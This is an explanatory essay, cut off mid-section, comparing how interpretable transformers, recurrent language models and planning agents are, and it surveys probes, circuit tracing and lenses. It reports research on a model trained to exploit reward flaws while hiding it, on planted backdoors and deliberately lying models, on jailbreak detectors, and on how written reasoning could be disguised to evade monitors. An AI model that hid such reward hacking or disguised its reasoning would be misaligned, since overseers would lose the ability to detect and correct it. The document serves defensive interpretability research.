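# Are transformers easier to interpret than recurrent, planning and brain-like AI systems?

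## What makes one kind of AI system easier to interpret than another?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal variables and the computations that link them. A neural network turns an input into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many steps of arithmetic, and turns the last of them into an output. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what happens at each step. Researchers can print out every weight and every activation, which is an intermediate number the network produces on a given input. The difficulty is finding out what these numbers represent, because they have no labels.

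Researchers have developed most current interpretability methods on transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey these methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They argue that the transformer's design lends itself to analysis because it is modular and its parts add their results to a shared channel, so researchers can study the computation one part at a time.

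Researchers were studying the internals of neural networks before the transformer was invented, although the field's recent success may be specific to transformers. Barez and colleagues trace this research back to, among others, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 followed the memory of a small recurrent network word by word through a sentence, and to researchers who rewrote recurrent networks as finite-state machines in the 1990s. Work on circuits, which are groups of components that together produce a behaviour, began with image-recognition networks.

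The question matters in practice because developers may not keep using transformers. Mamba and RWKV, two families of language model, already replace attention, the transformer's central mechanism, with recurrence. Some game-playing programs pair a network with a search through future moves, and some researchers propose systems that learn the way the brain does. If one of these designs replaced the transformer, interpretability methods that depend on the transformer's structure would no longer apply.

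### Four kinds of system

A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a tool for showing non-specialists the inside of a language model, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama model. The transformer assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what is already there:

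h_next = h + F(h)

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions in the text, and F for the computation one layer performs. The running sum is called the residual stream. The final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added, so a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to an answer. This sum is slightly idealised because transformers also rescale the vectors between steps, but for a fixed input the rescaling mostly multiplies each contribution by a constant.

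F has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. It copies more content from positions whose keys match the query better. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and compresses the result. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To write more than one token, the program appends the token it chose to the text and runs the whole model again.

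A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory of fixed size, the recurrent state, from each step to the next:

s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t)

The new state s_t depends on the old state and the current input x_t, and F is the same at every step. A transformer keeps separate vectors for every token it has read, and later positions can use any of them. A recurrent network has to fit whatever it will need later into s. By the three-hundredth word of a text, information about the third is no longer stored separately, so a researcher who wants to find it must work out how the network mixed it with everything that came after. Barez and colleagues list as open questions how such states store information and how to trace cause and effect across their updates. Modern recurrent language models differ less from transformers. Mamba is a state-space model, a recurrent network whose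 update rule allows parallel training, and it stacks its layers as a transformer does, each adding to a residual stream.

An agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Engineers usually train agents by rewarding an outcome, such as winning a game. A model-free agent has no separate component that predicts the results of its actions. Its core is a policy network, which maps the current situation to probabilities over actions. The weights may still contain knowledge of consequences learned in training (an implicit world model), but no identifiable part of the program holds it.

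A model-based agent does have such a part. An encoder compresses the observation into an internal state, z_t = E(o_t), and a transition model predicts the next state from the current one and a candidate action, z_{t+1} = T(z_t, a_t). Applying the transition model repeatedly produces a latent rollout, a sequence of future internal states for a given series of actions. A planner compares these rollouts and picks an action, although some agents use the predictions only to train a policy. Monte Carlo tree search, a common planner for board games, builds a tree of possible continuations, mostly explores the branches that have looked best so far, and plays the move it has explored most. The search is ordinary code, so anyone can read off which continuations it examined. The encoder, the transition model and the network that scores positions are learned, and they are as opaque as any other neural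 network.

These labels overlap. "Transformer" and "recurrent" describe how a computation is laid out, while "model-free" and "model-based" describe an agent's components and their purposes. A model-free agent can run on a recurrent network, and a transformer can serve as a world model. If an agent is harder to interpret than a chatbot, architecture is only one possible cause, because the two also differ in training, task, size and how many people have tried to interpret them.

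### The tools

Lincroft and colleagues divide interpretability tools into those that only read a network's activations and those that also change them. Researchers can read activations to find what information a network represents, and change them to test whether the network uses that information.

The simplest tool for reading a network's internal representations is the probe, a classifier trained to predict some property from them (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). For example, a researcher might record a language model's activations at one layer for several thousand words, label each word as a noun or verb, train a small linear classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new sentences. If it does well, the part of speech can be recovered from that layer. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare linear probes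 to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers.

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the vector at an intermediate layer by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and applying the lens at the word "Tower" after layer 20 puts "France" first and "Paris" third. This works because an intermediate vector in the residual stream has the same number of dimensions as the final one and usually a similar format. Where the formats differ, the results are misleading, so a refinement called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer.

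Activation patching intervenes on a model by overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the Eiffel Tower example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome", and then repeats the Colosseum run with one saved vector pasted in. If the answer changes to "Paris", that vector carried enough information to determine the city. Researchers usually measure the effect as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M might be the score of the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the input could lead to different interpretations of the same model, and gives tentative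 evidence that some corruptions make a model behave abnormally.

Probing and patching both require the researcher to guess what to look for. Inspecting single neurons would avoid the guess, but a neuron in a large language model rarely represents just one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggests this is because a network may store more features (properties of the input that it represents) than its vectors have dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap.

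One of the paper's small examples represents five features in two dimensions, as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is active, reading along either neighbouring direction gives a false signal of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and reading along either of the two farther directions gives −0.81. Setting negative numbers to zero removes the negative signals, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the positive ones. The scheme fails when several features are active together, so it is useful only if each feature is rare. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this interference with the matrix W^T W, where W maps features to dimensions. The off-diagonal entries measure how much each feature interferes with the others, and they grow as the network packs in more features.

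This argument does not depend on attention, so if it holds, recurrent networks and policy networks should face the same pressure to pack features together. But this packing, called superposition, is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

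A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. Researchers train a second, separate network to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D:

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Someone then looks at the texts on which each feature is active and names the feature. For example, they might call a feature that is active on passages about one breed of dog a "borzoi detector". Barez and colleagues note that such a label may reflect a subjective human choice.

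Sparse autoencoders describe vectors at one place in the network, while a transcoder describes a step of computation by learning to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. Transcoders that span several layers can show one feature giving rise to another. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where a feature for Jordan and a feature for sport combine into a feature for talk about basketball.

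Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs. Barez and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then reverses its advice when the patient says it was only stress. To fix this, an engineer writes pairs of texts, one firm and one compliant, averages the difference between their activations at some layer, and adds that average to the residual stream as the chatbot writes. The chatbot should then stick to its advice. Such directions often work worse on tasks that differ somewhat from the texts used to compute them.

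### What a successful probe leaves open

Probes take little compute and work on almost any AI system, so people tend to trust them more than they should. A probe can succeed for at least three reasons that have nothing to do with how the network reaches its output.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, because an early layer can compute something that no later layer reads. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with its target, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes that detect malicious requests from the activations of Google's Gemma 3 models. On the four-billion-parameter model, one probe scored 99.6 per cent on data like its training data but 29.5 per cent on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. The corresponding figures for the 27-billion-parameter model were 100 and 16.5 per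 cent, so using a larger model did not help. The paper suggests that the probes learned surface patterns of wording.

The remaining possibility is that the probe computed the answer itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) relays the concern that a large probe may "learn the task" from the activations, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the network. One remedy, due to John Hewitt and Percy Liang, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy demonstrates only its own capacity.

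None of these checks shows that the network uses the information. For that, someone has to intervene. If w is the direction that a linear probe reads, the researcher can delete it from the activation vector,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and see whether behaviour changes. A drop in performance is evidence of use, provided that the deletion took nothing else with it. No change is harder to read, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

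### Five tests of tractability

One workable measure of how easily a system can be interpreted is tractability, or how much of its behaviour researchers can explain and causally check for a given amount of work. Tractability breaks down into five questions that apply equally to a chatbot and a chess program.

1. Are there readable units? These may be neurons, directions, dictionary features or whole components, so long as a person can state what each stands for and predict when it will be active.

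2. Do interventions confirm them? Removing a unit should damage the behaviour it supposedly supports (necessity), keeping it while disabling the rest should preserve that behaviour (sufficiency), and unrelated behaviour should stay much as it was. The result should also survive a new random seed or a rephrased input.

3. What share of the behaviour do they explain? Even a causally confirmed mechanism can be one among several. Barez and colleagues put the typical share for a circuit at 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour under study, and that behaviour is usually a narrow one.

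4. How much human labour does the explanation take? Software can now label features and run sweeps of patches, but someone must still frame the question. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, nine of the ten who completed the exercise found signs of something potentially interesting in their own prompts. They had much more trouble designing an experiment that would show whether it was general.

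5. Does the method survive scale? A full set of cross-layer transcoders for a network with L layers and vectors of length d has a size proportional to d²(L² + 3L). Going from 18 layers to 36 multiplies it by 3.7, before any widening of the vectors. In agents and recurrent networks, scale also includes the number of time steps over which a cause may act.

Barez and colleagues propose five evaluation dimensions: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They leave out labour and scale, though they treat both as serious obstacles elsewhere in the survey. Any comparison between architectures needs both, because a method that succeeds on a toy agent after a year of work has not made agents of that kind practical to interpret.

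A system can be easy to interpret by one test and hard by another. A researcher can read a board-game program's entire search tree, delete a branch and see how the chosen move changes. But the tree does not explain why the program's neural network scored one position above another, which may be most of what the researcher wants to know.

### Four things that "carrying over" can mean

Claims that interpretability will or will not carry over to other architectures often run together four different outcomes.

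At a minimum, an interpretability tool has to run on the system. Patching requires only that a researcher can save and overwrite activations, and a sparse autoencoder requires only a supply of vectors, so both will run on nearly any network. The logit lens also needs intermediate vectors in roughly the same format as the final one, and attention maps need a model with attention layers. Barez and colleagues report that others have adapted steering, the tuned lens and several further methods to Mamba, RWKV and other non-standard models "with varying success". Even on a transformer, a tool that runs may not give a clear result. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each vector to a few of many small MLPs. A patch in one layer can change which MLPs the router selects later on, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the rerouting.

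A stronger outcome is that the same features or circuits turn up in a different kind of network. The idea that similar training produces similar internals is called universality. Sawant and Krejčí write that without it the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network would need its own explanation from scratch. That seems overstated. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks arrive at the same algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the encodings also converge. Recurring features and circuits support the weak form, while the evidence for the strong form rests largely on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. If only the weak form holds, researchers moving to a new architecture would know what to look for but would still have to find where it is.

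An explanation of a new architecture may or may not be as complete as one of a transformer. A tool could find a familiar circuit in a recurrent network that accounts for a fifth of the behaviour, while its counterpart in a transformer accounts for most of it. Reports that a method "works" on a new architecture often omit this comparison, which requires testing the same behaviour with the same measure in both architectures.

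The last outcome is that the result is as useful for safety, for instance in catching deception or predicting what a system will do in a new situation. Other systems would not need to achieve much to match transformers here. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review compiled by Apollo Research, states that many problems must be solved before the field can deliver many of its scientific and practical benefits, and Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested. A method can also be useful without explaining how a system works. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple linear probes on a language model with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The probes separated triggered from normal inputs with a score above 99 per cent, where guessing would score 50, although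 their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Such a detector might be valuable on any architecture, but it would not explain the backdoor's mechanism.

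## How well are transformer language models understood, and how much of that is owed to language?

Researchers can explain in detail how a transformer language model arrives at some of its answers, but fewer than half of those they have tried to explain. The most detailed explanations come from circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, which follows a single answer back through the network to the words of the prompt.

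### How circuit tracing works

The method begins with a substitution. The neurons in a transformer's MLPs tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for them. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

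ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists each feature's activation, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. E_ℓ and D_{k→ℓ} are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features.

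The substitute is a rough copy. On an 18-layer research model, the version with transcoder features chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, excluding those that were easy for the original. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position, as uninterpretable error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the vectors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match does not show that the copy computes the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

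Freezing makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear, so a single number can measure it:

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

The first factor is the activity of the source feature s, and the second is the combined strength of the direct paths from s to the target t. Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 3 and its paths to a feature for saying "Austin" have a combined strength of 0.2. The Texas feature then contributes 0.6 to the "Austin" feature's total input, which is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph shows every active feature, prompt token, error term and candidate output as a node, with the contributions on the arrows between them.

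About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the nodes that have little influence on the answer, which typically cuts their number tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Someone then labels the features and groups those that seem to do the same job.

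The finished graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested the graphs by intervening on the model itself. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

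They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which guards against fitting the explanation to the result. Some of the checks are still weaker than they look, because the procedure holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, so the effects below that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

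### A rhyme chosen in advance

Their study of rhyme is a good example of a successful trace. A model that writes one word at a time could improvise, finding a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find improvisation, but the graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the rhyme sound had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

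They then suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" at each position in the text. The final word changed only when they made the edit at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a planned word at that point made the line end with it 70 per cent of the time. The plan also affected the words leading up to the final one. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features gave a transition that suited "habit".

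Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the transcoder may lack features for the words it plans, and the method cannot distinguish these cases. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement, on prompts they chose, and they add that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour, but this range covers only behaviours for which someone has found a circuit.

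Part of what remains unexplained is attention, the component that sets transformers apart from recurrent networks. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small", the features for antonyms seemed to act by changing what the attention heads attended to. Circuit tracing freezes attention, so its graphs can show that information moved from one word to another but not why it moved there.

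The transcoder can also misrepresent the steps it does describe. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a small logical model whose computation was known in advance. The transcoder sometimes represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. It then matched the model's behaviour but not the way the model produced it. The post offers only preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models, but the concern applies directly to examples like Dallas, where the finding is the number of steps the model takes.

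The method has spread beyond the company that devised it. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have jointly published replications and extensions of it on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors make the explanation less faithful to the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can explain some behaviours without one. Earlier comparisons judged neurons by the MLP's compressed output. Arora and colleagues used the expanded vector inside the MLP and obtained circuits about a hundred times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinear function acting on each entry separately, which gives single entries a meaning that they lose when compression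 mixes them.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activity. Two scores then describe a circuit C:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

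completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can do the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without it. Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to both values. They performed as well as circuits of the same size built from sparse autoencoder features, once the researchers had also switched to a better method of estimating each neuron's effect. The better method needs one backward pass through the network, while their version of the older one needed ten.

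Agreement is a narrow grammatical rule, and the test sentences followed four templates. But Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on a version of Llama and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering those neurons changes the model's answer. The two-step computation therefore does not seem to be unique to Claude or an artefact of transcoders.

### Unspoken words

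Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, improved on the logit lens. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, whereas their Jacobian lens first estimates what those layers do on average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final vector at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts, then apply the usual rescaling and the output matrix W_U to get a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, either now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

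Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8" when prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. At intermediate layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

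The lens also supports the earlier finding about rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 ended one couplet with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When "fight" was swapped for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it. This experiment used a newer model and no transcoder, so the 2025 result is unlikely to have come from the transcoder alone.

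The directions that the lens can read never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but they affect what the model can report more than this share suggests. Gurnee and colleagues had the model think of an item and then name it. They split the vector for each concept into a readable part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the readable part for another item's brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

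Other processing bypasses the part the lens can read. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens is enough for safety monitoring, since well-practised misbehaviour might also run outside the part it can read.

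### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Confidence in sparse autoencoders was falling while circuit tracing was producing its first results. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model. They hoped that a detector built on a few meaningful features would generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can rely on incidental wording. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals.

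The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features fit the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information needed for the task.

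These probes did far better than those in *False Sense of Security*, whose accuracy collapsed on unfamiliar harmful requests. One possible reason is that Smith and colleagues had removed accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets. Sparse features had helped them find those differences. Even this advantage may not be unique to sparse features, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, spotted poor data about as well with simpler methods.

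Nobody knows which features a real language model has, so nobody can check whether an autoencoder has found them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises this problem, and two papers have tried to get around it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and the autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, with MLPs that allow only eight neurons per layer to be active at once, and treated those neurons as the true features. The vectors that a transcoder learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, against 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder (1 is a perfect match). This favours transcoders, which circuit tracing uses, although the model had only five layers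 and its designers had built it to be sparse.

Smith and colleagues responded by giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, while keeping them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. They also doubted that transcoders would transform the field. They proposed judging methods on tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and comparing those methods with the simplest alternatives. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability and contrast it with an ambitious one that aims for complete mechanistic understanding.

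The choice between them affects how much researchers would lose if developers abandoned transformers. Linear probes work on almost any network, but an attribution graph depends on a residual stream and on attention patterns that researchers can freeze. If the pragmatists are right about which tools are worth having, the field depends less on the transformer than the field's best-known results suggest.

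### An output layer made of words

Almost all of this evidence comes from systems that read and write text, and they may be interpretable partly because of the text rather than the transformer. Studying recurrent language models and transformers trained on game moves can help separate the two effects.

Text helps most clearly at the output. The Jacobian lens can display "spider" because the model's vocabulary contains that word. The displayed word can be in a different language from the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English word "big" at intermediate layers, and swapping "big" for "long" changed the Chinese answer to match.

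A vocabulary this large also includes words for things that matter to safety. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. On ordinary questions, including simple multiplication, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began to reply. It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither in the misaligned model at the same positions.

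A recurrent language model ends in the same kind of output layer, so the lens should also work on it if its intermediate vectors relate to the final one in a reasonably stable way. A game-playing network usually ends in a list of moves. The lens could still be computed, but it would translate an activation into moves. A researcher might learn that a vector favours a knight move but not whether it represents an exposed king or a trapped bishop, because the output has no entry for either.

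Words are an imperfect guide even in language models. The lens shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, and some ideas may have no short name. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

### Features labelled by other models

A dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model instead. In their sparse transformer study, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and describe what they had in common. The model then used only that description to predict whether the neuron would be active on each of 20 new passages. Half of these activated the neuron, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

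The neurons of their sparse model scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.61 for those of an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally accurately. If neurons in large models resemble those of the ordinary transformer, researchers could find a small circuit of 200 neurons and confirm its causal role, but still lack a usable description of most of its parts.

Such averages can also make a dictionary look more interpretable than it is. Smith and colleagues point out that the usual score counts every feature equally, although some features are active very often and hard to interpret. These features take part in much of the computation but barely affect the average. Smith and colleagues explored weighting each feature by how often it is active.

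An accurate description of the passages where a feature is active can still miss what the feature does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that helps to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. It was also active in a scientific citation, just before the publication year, 1995. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gave the year. A labelling model that saw only citations would probably have labelled it a feature for dates.

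The feature's role became clear from a plot of its activity on 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. This technique doesn't require words, so a researcher could also vary the pieces on a board and plot how a feature responds. A game's rules make the positions easy to generate.

Automated labelling would carry over to a recurrent language model almost unchanged, because the labelling model sees only the passages and the activity. For a game-playing agent, someone would first have to convert positions or screens into a form that the labelling model can interpret well. Researchers have also applied methods for finding candidate features outside language. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a network that had learned to estimate the value of each available action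 in a simple task. The autoencoders produced a number of features that people could interpret and many that were never active. Sparse decompositions have also been applied to a chess network.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can read it without examining the network's internals. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. They see it as valuable partly because of the transformer's structure. Within one pass through the network, a result computed at a late layer cannot return to an earlier layer. The model can feed it back only by writing a token and reading it on the next pass, so sufficiently long reasoning has to go through the text. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning by habit, though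 it doesn't need to.

A model's written account of its computation can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path in the attribution graph estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after the answer, so the example does not show that reasoning written beforehand is equally unreliable. The sum fits into a single pass, though, so the model did not need written steps to compute it.

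Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because ordinary development could remove it. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning legible. Penalising suspicious-looking reasoning may teach a model to write something harmless while behaving as before. Developers could also adopt designs that reason in internal vectors instead of text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well reasoning can be monitored and consider the results when deciding how to train and deploy a model.

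A recurrent language model can also write out its reasoning, but the structural argument for trusting that text may be weaker. The model's state passes from one step to the next, and depending on the update rule, a layer may be able to rework its earlier results without writing them down. A game-playing agent normally produces only actions, so it has no written reasoning to monitor unless its designers train it to explain itself.

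## Do tools built for transformers work on recurrent language models?

Tools that read or change the residual stream work about as well on recurrent language models as on transformers of similar size. They reveal much less about the recurrent state, where these models store information from earlier text. Researchers can copy a whole state from one run to another and predict how the model's answer will change. Splitting a state into parts a person can understand has only partly worked, and mainly in small models.

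### Steering, lenses and probes

Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream, as transformers do, so a tool that needs only this stream should run on them unchanged. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three such tools. It compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer of about the same size trained on the same dataset, and RWKV-v5 7b with Llama-2-7b-chat, a looser match because the two models were trained differently.

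In the steering test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour. One question asked whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. The researchers steered each model with vectors computed from pairs of opposite answers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 for survival instinct in Mamba and 0.2 for hallucination in BTLM. These are different behaviours, and each figure is the best result from any layer, so the gap does not measure how much harder Mamba is to steer. Several behaviours, including sycophancy, hardly changed in either model. In the larger pair, some behaviours shifted less in RWKV than in Llama, but RWKV responded more consistently.

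The tuned lens also worked. In three sizes of Mamba and an earlier version of RWKV, its predictions improved steadily with depth and beat the logit lens at every layer, as in transformers. Predictions from Mamba's early layers were poor, but Paulo and colleagues attribute this to a design choice unrelated to recurrence. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so a lens applied to an early layer mostly returns the most recent input token.

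The third test is the closest to a safety application. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM to answer falsely when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and truthfully when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and applied them to hard questions with "Bob", to see whether the probes could still recover the true answer. A probe based on the average difference between true and false examples scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, where guessing would score 0.5. For another type of probe, the paper reports 0.76 on Mamba and 0.52 on BTLM, but the 0.52 is probably a misprint, because the paper's task-by-task scores for BTLM average 0.71.

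The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. On Mamba, the same difference-based probe scored 0.98 for judging sentiment and 0.49 for modular addition. Neither model did well on modular addition even when the prompt called for the truth, and a probe cannot recover an answer that the model never computed.

Researchers can use any of these tools without knowing how the model reaches its output, and Paulo and colleagues did not test any method for finding circuits. Their results show that the tools perform comparably on recurrent models and transformers, but not whether the two kinds of model compute in the same way.

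### Comparing features

Neurons are a poor basis for comparing the two architectures, because Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared sparse autoencoder features instead. They chose a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. They trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens. Then they searched all of Mamba's features for the best match to each Pythia feature:

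ρ_i = max_j corr(a_i, b_j)

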